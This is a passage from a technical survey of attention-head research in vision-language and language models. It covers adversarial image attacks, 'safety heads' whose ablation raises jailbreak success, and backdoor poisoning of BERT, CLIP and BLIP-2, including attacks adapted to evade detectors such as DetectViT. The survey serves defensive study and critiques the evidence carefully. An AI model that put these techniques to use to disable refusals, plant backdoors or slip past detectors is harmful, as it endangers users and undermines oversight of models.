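Wang and colleagues compared different sets of heads on InternVL-2.5. The choice of heads made less difference than the choice of layers, and they conclude that the attack does not depend on one fixed set. Constraining a moderate share of the heads was enough for strong results, but constraining too few could make the attack less reliable.

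This is decent evidence that the objective doesn't need to include particular heads. If it had to include five heads with different numbers, a random 40% would contain all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Heads outside the selection can still change, though, because they receive the same altered image tokens. In Attention Hijacking's plots, image tokens came to dominate in all the heads shown, even though the default objective covers fewer than half.

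The comparison therefore doesn't show which heads the finished attack works through. A researcher could find out by applying the test for head-specific vulnerability to the few heads that shift under the plain attack, but restoring their normal attention instead of removing the heads. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

Their results for layers are more informative. Applying the objective to every layer worked best. When they applied it to a single layer, early and middle layers generally gave better results on unrelated questions than late ones, perhaps because a change there affects more later layers. Lietzow and colleagues found their heads mostly in the second half of the network, so the two studies may not describe the same heads. The layer results also come from InternVL-2.5, which Lietzow and colleagues did not test, and the tasks were very different.

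### Attention as a guide to image regions

Attention can also help an attacker decide which parts of a picture to change. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) prompt Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the original picture and record how strongly the words of its description attend to each patch. Their attack, SAGA, changes pixels in the most-attended regions first, then moves to others in stages. It uses three public CLIP models to choose pixel changes that make the image's vector more similar to that of the attacker's caption. Attention affects only where the changes are made, and the attacker needs no access to the victim's weights.

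Kwak and colleagues attribute shifts in attention between regions to the softmax. If an attack lowers the scores in one region and leaves the others unchanged, the remaining regions gain attention in proportion to what they already had. For example, if three regions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.3, the others rise to 0.42 and 0.28. The changes they measured were moderately correlated with this prediction (0.41) when the attack stayed inside the most-attended region, but not when it changed a random region.

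SAGA succeeded on 52% of images against Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 36% for the best earlier attack. An attack counted as successful if a language model scored the similarity between the new description and the attacker's caption above 0.5. Most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on attention. With the same staged schedule, the attack succeeded on 47.2% of images when it used random regions and 46.2% when it used the least-attended regions. Choosing regions by attention therefore added about 5 of the 16 points. Moving between regions mattered more. When the attack stayed on a single region, its average success rate over four models fell from 49% to 35%.

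SAGA does not distinguish heads, because its map is an average over all the heads in one layer.

### Attacks across several images

A model that reads a web page may receive several pictures at once, with an attacker controlling only one or two of them. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this situation. They learned two universal perturbations on an open model, Mantis-CLIP, and tested them on that model and seven others.

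Three of the five parts of the attack's objective concern the decoder's attention. One makes the attention weights differ as much as possible from those for clean images. Another makes tokens from clean images and text attend more to the altered images, which spreads the attack's influence beyond the images the attacker controls. The third reduces attention from image tokens to labels such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on where an image appears in the sequence.

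A decoder token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the attack can influence a clean picture only if an altered picture comes before it. Altering the first two pictures did work best, but altering the last two was only slightly less effective. The answer comes after all the pictures, so its tokens can attend to an altered picture in any position.

On average, seven of these models gave wrong answers 75.8% of the time under LAMP and 56.3% under the strongest earlier attack. These rates may include mistakes the models would have made on clean images. On one dataset, removing one or two parts of LAMP's objective only reduced its success rate from 73.4% to between 67.1% and 70.3%.

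Ishmam and colleagues' equations do not select specific heads, although they write in their introduction that the first attention term helps the attack target them. That term averages the attention weights over all the heads in a layer before comparing them with the clean weights, and the other two terms average over every head and layer.

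## Heads linked to refusing harmful requests

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets a model to comply anyway is a jailbreak. Researchers use the term "safety head" in different ways. It can mean an attention head whose output differs between harmful and harmless requests, one whose removal makes the model refuse less often, or one that an image can disable. Linear probes test only whether the output differs, and ablation tests only whether refusals depend on the head. To show that an image disables a head, a researcher would have to change the pixels, see the head's output change, then restore the original output and see the refusals return.

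### Detecting harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that in text-only models, the internal state at the last word of the request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while the state at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. Deleting those formatting tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9%.

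Attention heads may contribute more to detecting harmful requests than to refusing them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pairs of text models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Attention layers already carried the stronger signal of harm before that training. In the trained assistants, the feed-forward networks were mostly responsible for producing refusals. Changing attention affected refusal, but much less when the researchers restored the original output of the later feed-forward networks. Removing a head could therefore reduce refusals just by depriving those networks of information.

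Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested what safety heads do in two text-only models. They found the heads by ablation, then asked each model whether a request was harmful, so that it had to say "yes" instead of refusing. Setting the safety heads to zero cut the share of requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat recognised as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure stayed at 97.1%. Multiplying the heads' output by five raised Llama's figure to 96.2% and lowered Qwen's to 44.6%, apparently because Qwen became too inclined to refuse. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly recognise harm in Llama and mainly produce refusals in Qwen.

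*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that some heads contribute to refusal both when a request is harmful and when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so these heads may not be specific to harm.

### Probing a vision-language model

In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for safety heads in the language decoders of models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B. They recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt and trained a separate linear probe on each head.

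The harmful examples came from MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture. A typical picture has the name of an illegal activity written at the bottom, and the text prompt is a request for the steps to perform "this activity", without naming it. When Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on 10% of the data, the probes were over 80% accurate for more than half of the heads. With two training examples, one safe and one unsafe, they were that accurate for only a few heads. The same heads scored well across 20 repeats with different examples, and Zheng and colleagues call these the safety heads.

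Training a probe on only two examples is a demanding test because the probe can do little more than separate those two points. It will work on new examples only if the most obvious difference between them also separates safe from unsafe examples in general.

### What the probes may have learned

A probe could score well by recognising the subject or style of the examples rather than harm. MM-SafetyBench contains only unsafe examples, so Zheng and colleagues took their safe ones from another research team, who had used GPT-4 to write harmless questions and turned them into pictures with MM-SafetyBench's procedure. Using the same procedure should make the pictures look similar, though some difference in style may remain. The topics still differ, because the safe questions cover nine subjects, such as daily activities and health, while the unsafe ones cover 13 scenarios, such as malware and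 fraud.

One of Zheng and colleagues' own results supports this concern. A classifier that used only LLaVA's image encoder, which never receives the question, separated the safe and unsafe examples with 93% to 94% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the decoder's safety heads. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two groups in MM-SafetyBench differ only in their pictures, but the encoder could still have responded to how the two teams made those pictures rather than to harmful content.

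On another dataset, VLGuard, the encoder scored 50%, which is chance, and the decoder's heads scored 98.4%. VLGuard's training set pairs each harmless picture with both a safe and an unsafe question, so the picture alone reveals much less about whether a request is harmful. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench also classified 88.6% of VLGuard's examples correctly without retraining. This is the best evidence that the safety heads carry information about harm that isn't specific to one dataset.

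The transfer worked best with roughly 16 to 40 heads and got worse with more, even though accuracy on MM-SafetyBench kept rising. One would expect this if the additional heads mainly captured differences specific to MM-SafetyBench. So the fact that over half of the heads exceed 80% is weak evidence that half of the decoder detects harm. A useful control would be to train probes to separate two harmless datasets from different sources and check whether the same heads score highest.

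### Removing the heads

Zheng and colleagues then removed the 32 heads that scored best with two examples. The refusal rate fell by 15% (they do not specify whether this means percentage points), and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, barely changed. Removing 64 heads damaged the model's general ability.

The paper twice reports that refusals increased when they must have decreased. It first reports that removing random heads increased refusals, but the next sentence states that removing another set "also reduces" them. It later reports that removing more safety heads steadily increased refusals, which would contradict the paper's whole argument.

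With that correction, the comparison with random heads is less favourable than it first appears. Removing 32 random heads also reduced refusals, but the model began to write irrelevant answers. Zheng and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted an irrelevant answer as a failure to refuse. The main difference was that removing the safety heads did less damage. This suggests that the safety heads have a specific role in refusal, but it does not meet the test for head-specific vulnerability, which requires that removing random heads not reduce refusals.

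Counting refusal phrases can overstate either compliance or refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that removing the first attention layer of a small Qwen model eliminated refusal phrases, but the model was writing gibberish, not harmful answers. In another Qwen model, removing 200 heads made 46% of the answers start with an apology for not understanding the question. A search for "I'm sorry" would count those as refusals.

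*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) reports a much larger effect in vision-language models. For each model, it ranked heads by their importance for 100 harmful examples the model had refused, then discarded those that also ranked highly on harmless questions about photographs. Removing the top five remaining heads raised attack success on previously refused inputs by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. These five heads may have mattered more than the 32 in Zheng and colleagues' work because they were chosen by their importance to the model's response instead of by how well a probe can read them.

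### Whether adding images removes safety heads

Zheng and colleagues also suggest that vision-language models are easier to jailbreak because they have fewer safety heads. They found fewer in LLaVA when it received images than when it received harmful text alone, and its refusal rate was 24% lower. A version of LLaVA with additional safety training had more safety heads and a refusal rate of 81.28%, compared with 41.92% for the ordinary version.

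This is a correlation across three conditions, which differed in where the harmful content appeared as well as in the number of heads. The harmful content was in the words in the text-only condition, but it is mostly in the picture in MM-SafetyBench. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. With harmful images and harmless questions, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time.

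*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an image with no information about the task made three models refuse more often and had no effect on three others, but made two open models refuse less often, by 33 and 39 percentage points. A 24% drop in refusals could therefore happen without any loss of safety heads.

### A detector built on safety heads

A defender can use the information in the safety heads, regardless of how much those heads contribute to refusal. Zheng and colleagues joined the outputs of the selected heads into one vector and trained a logistic regression on it to classify each prompt as harmless or malicious. The classifier runs before the model writes its first word. The system then adds to the prompt either a note that the request is safe or an instruction to refuse, and the model answers as usual.

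The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, no detector | MM-SafetyBench, detector | VLGuard, no detector | VLGuard, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.21 | 3.57 | 83.87 | 2.55 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 77.74 | 4.77 | 46.42 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85 | 3.46 | 56.81 | 1.24 |

Zheng and colleagues summarise this as a reduction from over 80% to between 1% and 5%. The final rates were in that range, but only three of the six starting rates were above 80%. The effect on ordinary users was small. The share of harmless requests that a model answered fell by about five points at most, for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench.

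Without the detector, LLaVA refused only about 13% of the malicious prompts in MM-SafetyBench, yet a simple classifier could use its attention heads to label 95% of all prompts correctly. If the classifier was responding to harm, LLaVA's heads contained the information needed to refuse, but the model usually didn't use it. This makes it less likely that LLaVA answers such prompts because it has lost the heads that detect them.

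The approach also works without images. *AISA* (2026) builds a similar detector for text-only models and finds that most of the useful heads are in the middle layers.

### One head in Llama-2

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, which accepts only text. They disabled one of the model's 1,024 heads for each harmful request, and the average attack success rate over three datasets rose from 4% to 64%. Deng and colleagues also removed one head from this model, but success on AdvBench rose only from 16.0% to 20.8%, though the two experiments differed in several ways.

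| | Zhou and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Harmful request in a plain template | Harmful request with a jailbreak |
| Choice of head | For each request, the head that most changes the model's next-word probabilities | Heads chosen once for the model, by activation patching between ordinary and jailbreak prompts and then ablation |
| Change to the head | Flattened attention | Output set to zero |
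| Length of answer | 128 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Judge | Absence of refusal phrases, with filters for short or repetitive answers | GPT-4 |

Deng and colleagues' higher starting rate probably comes from the jailbreak in their prompts. Their rate was higher even though their judge was stricter, counting an answer as a success only if it gave meaningful harmful help. Zhou and colleagues counted most answers that lacked a refusal phrase.

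Flattened attention means that Zhou and colleagues made the head's query or key matrix almost zero. All the attention scores then become nearly equal, and the head copies an average of everything it can attend to. Take an invented prompt of ten tokens, in which one harmful word has a value of 5 in the direction that signals harm and the other nine tokens have a value of −2. If the head gives 0.91 of its attention to the harmful word and 0.01 to each of the others, it adds

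0.91 × 5 + 9 × 0.01 × (−2) = 4.37

Setting the output to zero removes this signal. Flattening the attention gives

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.3

After flattening, the head contributes evidence that the request is harmless. Flattening a head, like reversing its sign, can therefore do more than remove its contribution.

Zhou and colleagues' other experiments suggest that this difference explains most of the gap. Flattening a single head chosen for a whole dataset still raised success by 0.63 on one dataset and 0.58 on another, so choosing the head separately for each request mattered little. But when Zhou and colleagues instead shrank a head's values almost to zero, which is close to what Deng and colleagues did, success changed by only +0.01 and −0.01. So both studies found that removing one fixed head from Llama-2 has little effect.

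Zhou and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the heads extract information crucial for safety, and that a head's influence may persist after ablation because models contain so much redundancy. The flattened heads may also mislead later layers. Zhou and colleagues flattened all 1,024 heads one at a time, and for most heads this had almost no effect on safety.

Deng and colleagues found a small effect that was specific to the selected heads. Removing two of them raised attack success on AdvBench to 27.1%, and removing three raised it to 34.0%. It stayed at 15.6% when they removed one, two or three random heads, averaged over three random groups. They also found "continuation heads", which help the model carry on with a harmful answer, and built a defence that strengthens the safety heads' influence and counteracts the continuation heads. The defence reduced attack success on another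 dataset, JailbreakBench, from 26% to 11%, compared with 24% when they applied it to random heads.

Results for other text-only models vary just as widely. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 supposed safety heads reversed at most one refusal in each of three models, including Llama 3, and zeroing 20 random heads reversed none. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that removing eight heads raised attack success on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. Those eight were heads whose activity jailbreak prompts suppress, which the paper distinguishes from heads that continue to signal harm during an attack. Heads that meet one paper's definition of a safety head can evidently matter far more to refusal than heads that meet another's.

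If removing a head has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the head is unimportant, because language models can compensate for a missing component, as *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) notes.

### Spreading refusal across more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, training might spread it over many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried this on four models. They first ranked each model's heads by how strongly they write in the refusal direction r, which is the model's average internal state on harmful prompts minus its average state on harmless ones. A head with output o gets the score

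|o · r| / ‖r‖

Removing the highest-scoring heads made the models produce more harmful answers, and in one example from Llama 3, removing about 50 heads was enough. Most of these heads in Llama-2 were in the middle and upper layers, but the most important head that Zhou and colleagues found was in layer 2, so two reasonable methods can find safety heads in quite different parts of the same model.

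Huang and colleagues then trained the models further with a method called attention head dropout. While a model learns from a harmful prompt, the method switches off each head with a probability of one half and doubles the output of the rest, which keeps the expected total the same. The model has to learn to refuse with whichever heads remain. All heads stay on for harmless prompts. The training loss is

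L = 0.2 × L(harmful prompts) + 0.8 × L(harmless prompts)

where each term is small when the model reproduces the answer it gave before this training.

After the training, Huang and colleagues had to remove many more heads to get the same rise in harmful answers. Jailbreaks also worked much less often. Four attack methods had produced harmful answers between 38% and 100% of the time before the training. Afterwards, they did so at most 2% of the time for Llama-2, Llama 3 and Qwen, and between 0.67% and 21% of the time for Qwen-2. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most 2.5 points. The refusal rate on harmless questions that sound harmful rose by two points for Llama-2 and fell slightly for the other models.

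These improvements are large, but dropout may not be responsible for all of them, because the main comparisons are with the original models, not with models given the same additional safety training with every head switched on. Huang and colleagues also do not say in the main text whether they created new attacks against the retrained models, which would be a harder test than reusing prompts made for the original ones.

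None of the four models accepts images, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about vision-language models. Researchers could apply the same training to the decoder of a model like LLaVA. It should help more against an image that disables a few particular heads than against one that disturbs most heads at once.

### From ablation to images

These ablations require access to the model's weights, so an attacker could not perform them with an image alone. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) report in *Seeing No Evil* that perturbed images can reduce a model's attention to its safety instructions, averaged over heads. This average doesn't show which heads changed or whether those heads matter for refusal. In tests on jailbreaks, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that coarse measures of where attention goes did not explain when models complied, but removing carefully selected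 heads reduced compliance.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to a direct test by removing safety heads from a model that was already under attack. They paired harmful text requests with images containing perturbations of up to 64/255, optimised on LLaVA-1.5-7B. These attacks succeeded 65.1% of the time with no heads removed, 70.8% with 16 removed, 69.9% with 32 and 93.4% with 64, while the score for general ability only fell from 30.8 to 29.3.

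Removing 32 heads may have had little effect because the images had already disabled those heads, or because the heads mattered little for these requests. The jump at 64 suggests that some of the additional heads still supported refusals during the attack, but Zheng and colleagues do not report results for removing 64 random heads from the attacked model.

Their detector also worked on perturbed images, reducing the success rate of this attack from 65.11% to 7.26% without any training on it. The safety heads therefore carried a usable signal in most of the cases where the model had failed to refuse. That signal may have come from the text, since the requests were openly harmful. Zheng and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on the detector. A white-box attacker could attempt one with projected gradient descent, because the detector is a logistic regression and therefore differentiable.

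## Heads changed by poisoned training data

The attacks described so far exploit trained heads, but an attacker who plants a backdoor during training can change the heads themselves. For example, the attacker might add a small patch of black and white pixels to some of the training images and label those images "banana", so that the trained model calls any picture with the patch a banana.

A backdoor attacker can choose a trigger and then train the heads to respond to it, whereas a perturbation found after training has to work through whatever the heads already respond to.

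### Training heads to attend to a trigger

The clearest example comes from text-only models. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, planted backdoors in BERT, a small language model, while training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The training loss was

L = L(clean reviews) + L(triggered reviews) − (average attention to the trigger)

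where the last term covers several randomly chosen heads in each layer. Making L small therefore teaches those heads to attend to the trigger.

The added attention term made a large difference when the attack was otherwise weak. In one test, Lyu put a rare word into 1% of the training reviews, all of which already had the label the attacker wanted, so no label was wrong. The attack succeeded 21.8% of the time without the term and 100% of the time with it, while accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly, from 90.1% to 91.2%. The number of heads used per layer, from 2 to 12, made little difference. Training heads in only one layer worked less well, with a success rate of 81.2% for the best layer.

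The attacker therefore doesn't need to find heads that already have a suitable role. But the finished backdoor may not depend on the chosen heads, because training could also have made the other heads respond to the trigger.

Attention also shifts towards triggers when the attacker uses ordinary poisoned data. In one of Lyu's backdoored BERT models, a head attended mainly to "brilliant" in a positive review. When Lyu added the trigger word "entirely", the head attended to that instead, and the model classified the review as negative. Lyu calls this attention focus drifting. On IMDB film reviews, 79% of backdoored models had at least one head that drifted from an emotionally loaded word to the trigger, compared with 10% of clean models. For heads that usually attend to punctuation or formatting tokens, the figures were 86% and 1%.

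Lyu then removed the drifting heads, which raised accuracy on triggered IMDB reviews by 31 percentage points. The backdoor had caused errors on about 97% of these reviews, so roughly two-thirds were still wrong. This gain may not be due to the drifting heads in particular. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, so enough damage to any heads could raise accuracy from 3% towards 50%. Lyu did not compare the result with removing random heads. The removal also blocked part of the residual stream, which made it harsher than ordinary ablation.

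### Which heads change in a poisoned CLIP

In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for changed heads in CLIP's large image encoder. They built two classifiers on it and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One received clean data, and the other data with triggers from BadNets, an early backdoor attack that changes a few pixels to black or white. They then used TextSpan, the algorithm that describes heads in words, to find the top five concepts for individual heads. The table shows how many of the five stayed the same when the trigger appeared.

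| Head | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 | 5 |

Three of the four heads changed greatly after poisoned training, and the fourth did not change. (The layer 22 head is head 8 in the table but the fifth head in the paper's text.) Hu and colleagues write that the changes are concentrated in the deeper layers, but all four heads come from the encoder's last four layers, so the table can't show whether earlier layers changed less.

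The concepts are hard to interpret. They come from the labels of another dataset. The list for head 6 in layer 23 includes balconies, bathrooms and bedrooms, none of which is a CIFAR-10 category.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the changes in these heads probably explain the attack's high success rate, but they did not test this by removing or restoring them. The trigger may have changed the tokens in earlier layers, and the late heads may only pass that change on. The head whose concepts stayed the same could also contribute to the wrong output. TextSpan describes how a head's output varies between images, so it could miss a vector that the trigger adds equally to every image. Activation patching from the clean version of an image, with random heads as a control, would show whether the changed heads cause the wrong label.

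In the same paper, Hu and colleagues propose an attack that leaves the images unchanged. The attacker chooses a concept, such as water, and relabels the 1% of training images in which it is strongest. The resulting model might then classify a duck on a lake as a boat. This kind of backdoor could be harder to find by looking at attention, since a clean model's heads may also attend to the water.

### Detecting captured heads

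*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect triggers in image transformers by comparing heads while the model processes an image. The method doesn't need the training data or the model's answer. (This is not the group that trained models with attention head dropout.)

For each head, DetectViT takes the class token's attention to the patches and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then computes two scores for each layer:

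1. The overlap score is the average cosine similarity between the attention weights of every pair of heads. It is high when all the heads attend to the same patches.
2. The concentration score measures how much the heads differ in how widely they spread their attention. The method computes each head's entropy, H = − Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is its attention to patch i, and takes the variance of H across the heads.

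If an image has four patches and two heads each give 0.97 of their attention to a different patch and 0.01 to each of the others, their overlap is about 0.02. If a trigger makes both heads attend to the same patch, the overlap rises to 1. For the concentration score, a head with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.17, while one that attends equally to all four patches has an entropy of 1.39. In a layer with two heads of each kind, the variance of entropy across heads is 0.37, compared with zero if all four heads are equally concentrated.

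DetectViT takes the highest value of each score across all layers and flags an image if either value exceeds its threshold. Huang and colleagues set each threshold at three standard deviations above the score's mean on 128 clean images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

They tested it mainly on four attacks, adding triggers to 5% of the test images. The last two columns are percentages.

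| Attack | Model | Test images | Trigger | Triggered images detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | Caltech-101 | One patch in a corner | 100.0 | 1.58 |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | Tiny ImageNet | Several patches | 90.8 | 5.94 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | One patch in the centre | 100.0 | 0.17 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's image encoder | COCO | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96.0 | 3.00 |

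The overlap score alone detected nearly all the patch triggers that the full method caught, but none of the faint patterns in BadVision. The concentration score alone detected 96% of those patterns. Huang and colleagues explain that a prominent patch captures nearly all the heads, while a faint pattern captures some much more than others.

They also argue that heads naturally attend to different parts of a clean image, but their measurements only partly support this. In CLIP, the average overlap on clean images reached 0.878 in the layer where it was highest, compared with 0.998 on triggered ones. The heads in that layer therefore attend to similar patches even without a trigger.

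DetectViT's low false alarm rate for BadCLIP depends on the calibration images. With 128 images from each of six other datasets, it flagged between 2.65% and 8.52% of clean images instead of 0.17%. In the BadVision test, DetectViT flagged 96 of 100 triggered images and about 57 of 1,900 clean ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. That share would be much higher if only one image in 10,000 contained a trigger.

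A trigger can also capture a head that poisoning did not change. TrojViT puts its backdoor in the final classification layer and leaves the encoder's heads unchanged, yet DetectViT detects most of its triggers, because the trigger patches capture attention as adversarial patches do at test time. DetectViT can therefore flag a suspicious image without showing that training changed any head. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the captured heads cause the wrong output.

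### Attackers who hide the attention pattern

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about DetectViT and train the backdoor to keep one or both scores low. In the table, clean performance means accuracy for BadViT and BadCLIP, and the CIDEr caption score for BadVision.

| Attack | Score kept low | Triggered images detected (%) | Attack success (%) | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
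| BadViT | Overlap | 100.0 | 99.8 | 81.7 |
| BadViT | Both | 100.0 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| BadCLIP | Overlap | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.3 | 14.9 | 61.4 |
| BadVision | Concentration | 0.0 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| BadVision | Both | 0.0 | 11.0 | 83.0 |

The defence worked well against BadViT. Keeping the overlap low raised the concentration score, and trying to keep both low halved the model's clean accuracy without avoiding detection. TrojViT's results did not change, because the added penalty affects only the encoder and the backdoor is outside it. The penalty is therefore a poor test of adaptation for TrojViT, since an attacker could instead redesign the trigger patches to capture less attention.

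The BadVision result contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress these signs without destroying the attack. The adapted attack succeeded on 35% of triggered images, compared with 99% for the original, but it avoided detection every time and hardly affected clean captions. DetectViT missed only 4% of the original attack's triggered images, so the adapted attack is much more useful to an attacker who needs to avoid detection.

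Backdoors trained with Lyu's attention term can escape detection in a different way. AttenTD, an earlier detector from the same thesis, inserts candidate words into clean text and checks whether any head's attention drifts towards them. It was 94% to 97% accurate on ordinary backdoored BERT models, but only 50% to 67% accurate on a set where half the models were trained with the attention term and half were clean, so guessing would score 50%. The attacks had strengthened the pattern that AttenTD looks for, but AttenTD can detect it only if one of its candidate words is close enough to the trigger. DetectViT avoids this problem because it examines each image that a user submits, so any trigger is already in the input.

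### From image encoders to complete vision-language models

Huang and colleagues tested the image encoders of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 but not the heads in LLaVA's language decoder. DetectViT measures attention from the class token, which a decoder doesn't have, and they acknowledge that it may not work on image encoders that lack a class token either. To use it in a decoder, a researcher would have to measure from another token, such as the last one in the prompt. The thresholds would also need to come from clean pairs of images and questions, because a question about one small object could make many heads attend to the same place without any trigger.

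A backdoor can also sit between the encoder and the decoder. Lyu's TrojVLM attack on BLIP-2 trains only the Q-Former, a small transformer that turns the encoder's output into 32 tokens for the language model. The trigger is a 20 × 20 pixel square that makes the model insert the attacker's text into an otherwise accurate caption. The attack succeeded on 97.6% to 99.7% of triggered images, depending on the dataset and the inserted text.

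The image encoder and language model stay frozen during this training, so comparing their heads with those of a clean copy would reveal no change. Lyu's attention maps show that some of the Q-Former's output tokens respond to the trigger, but the maps don't show its heads separately. The attack still had a high success rate when Lyu set all the image tokens to zero except the 1% that contained the trigger, so those tokens are largely sufficient. This experiment doesn't identify the heads that use them, but it was done on a multimodal model, whereas the results on attention drift and on training chosen heads come only from text models.

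### Backdoors in CLIP's image and text encoders

In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested which parts of CLIP carry a backdoor. They reproduced five existing attacks on a small CLIP model, mostly using CIFAR-10. For four of the attacks, they paired the poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder, then the poisoned text encoder with a clean image encoder.

Three attacks depended on the image encoder: BadEncoder, ContrastivePoisoning and the version of BadCLIP that DetectViT detected. Each succeeded at least 99.9% of the time when only the image encoder was poisoned, but about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten categories, when only the text encoder was poisoned. The fourth attack, ToxicTextCLIP, poisons captions instead of images. Its success rate stayed near zero in every combination of clean and poisoned encoders, so poisoning the captions did not produce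 a text encoder that reliably carried the backdoor.

The fifth attack is also called BadCLIP, but it combines an image trigger with a learned prompt. It succeeded every time with both parts and about 10% of the time when Xiang and colleagues replaced either one with a clean version. It also succeeded every time in another test where a classifier used only the image features, so those features alone may still account for much of its effect.

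None of the five attacks depended on the text encoder alone, so Xiang and colleagues built one that does. Their attack, BadTextTower, trains the text encoder to treat a query for an automobile as a query for an airplane when the query contains the trigger "xbtd". It succeeded on 99.1% of airplane images, while the success rate through the image encoder alone was 0.17%. In another test, the poisoned CLIP selected from several pictures made by a clean image generator. With the trigger, it selected the attacker's target 75 percentage points more often.

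DetectViT would have nothing to detect in these pictures, because they contain no trigger and the image encoder is effectively clean. A defender would have to examine the text encoder too. Even for the three attacks that depend on the image encoder, swapping whole encoders doesn't show whether the backdoor is in a few attention heads, many of them, or the feed-forward networks.

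## Whether attacks depend on particular heads

Attention heads are separate routes for an attack only if altering a few of them is enough to change the model's output and blocking one route leaves others open. Both conditions are less plausible if heads are redundant, meaning that several carry much the same information. An attack could then work through what the heads have in common, and neutralising a few of them might have little effect.

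Tests on CLIP's text-reading heads showed a head-specific vulnerability, but only to written words in an image. The evidence on faint perturbations is less direct. Much of it comes from experiments in which researchers scrambled or ignored parts of attention while building an attack, to see whether this made the attack more or less effective.

### Shuffling heads during an attack

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, built transfer attacks on ViT-B/16, an image classifier. They argue that many heads in a layer attend to similar parts of an image, and report that the classifier kept high accuracy when they switched off 30% to 50% of its heads at random.

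Their attack shuffles the attention maps among the heads of a layer and leaves the value vectors in place. Take a layer with three heads, whose attention maps are A₁, A₂ and A₃ and whose values are V₁, V₂ and V₃. The heads normally compute

A₁V₁, A₂V₂, A₃V₃

and after a shuffle they might compute

A₃V₁, A₁V₂, A₂V₃

If the first head normally copies colour from a dog's ear and the third attends to the grass, giving the first head the third's attention pattern makes it copy colour from the grass. Liu and colleagues drew a new shuffle of the attention patterns at each of the attack's ten steps, so the attack could not tune the image to one fixed pairing of attention patterns and copied content.

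Liu and colleagues tested head shuffling on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255, varying the probability of shuffling each layer and the share of heads shuffled within it. The adversarial images generally transferred better to other classifiers as both increased, although shuffling every head in about half the layers could make transfer worse. They conclude that perturbations exploit information that redundant heads share rather than relying on specific heads.

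The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because shuffling also changes the attack. An image optimised over many shuffles has to work without any fixed pairing. The result shows that such images exist, but an ordinary attack might still produce images that depend on a few heads. The values also stay in place, so even the shuffled attack could act mainly on what a few heads copy. A direct test would neutralise different groups of heads when running the model on the finished images, to find which groups the attack depends on.

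The gain may also have little to do with heads. Randomly masking attention scores improved transfer too, as did randomly switching off units in the feed-forward networks. All these changes could help by keeping the perturbation from overfitting to the model it was built on.

Four of the seven other classifiers were convolutional networks, which have no attention heads, so attacks that succeed against them can't be exploiting heads in the victim model. The full attack, which combines shuffling with four other techniques, succeeded on 77.7% of images against ResNet-50 and 91.1% against MobileNetV2.

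The full attack raised the average success rate from 54.1% to 86.9%. Both averages include ViT-B/16 itself, which the plain attack already fooled 97.4% of the time. Across the other seven models, the average rose from 47.9% to 85.0%. These figures don't show how much the shuffling contributed.

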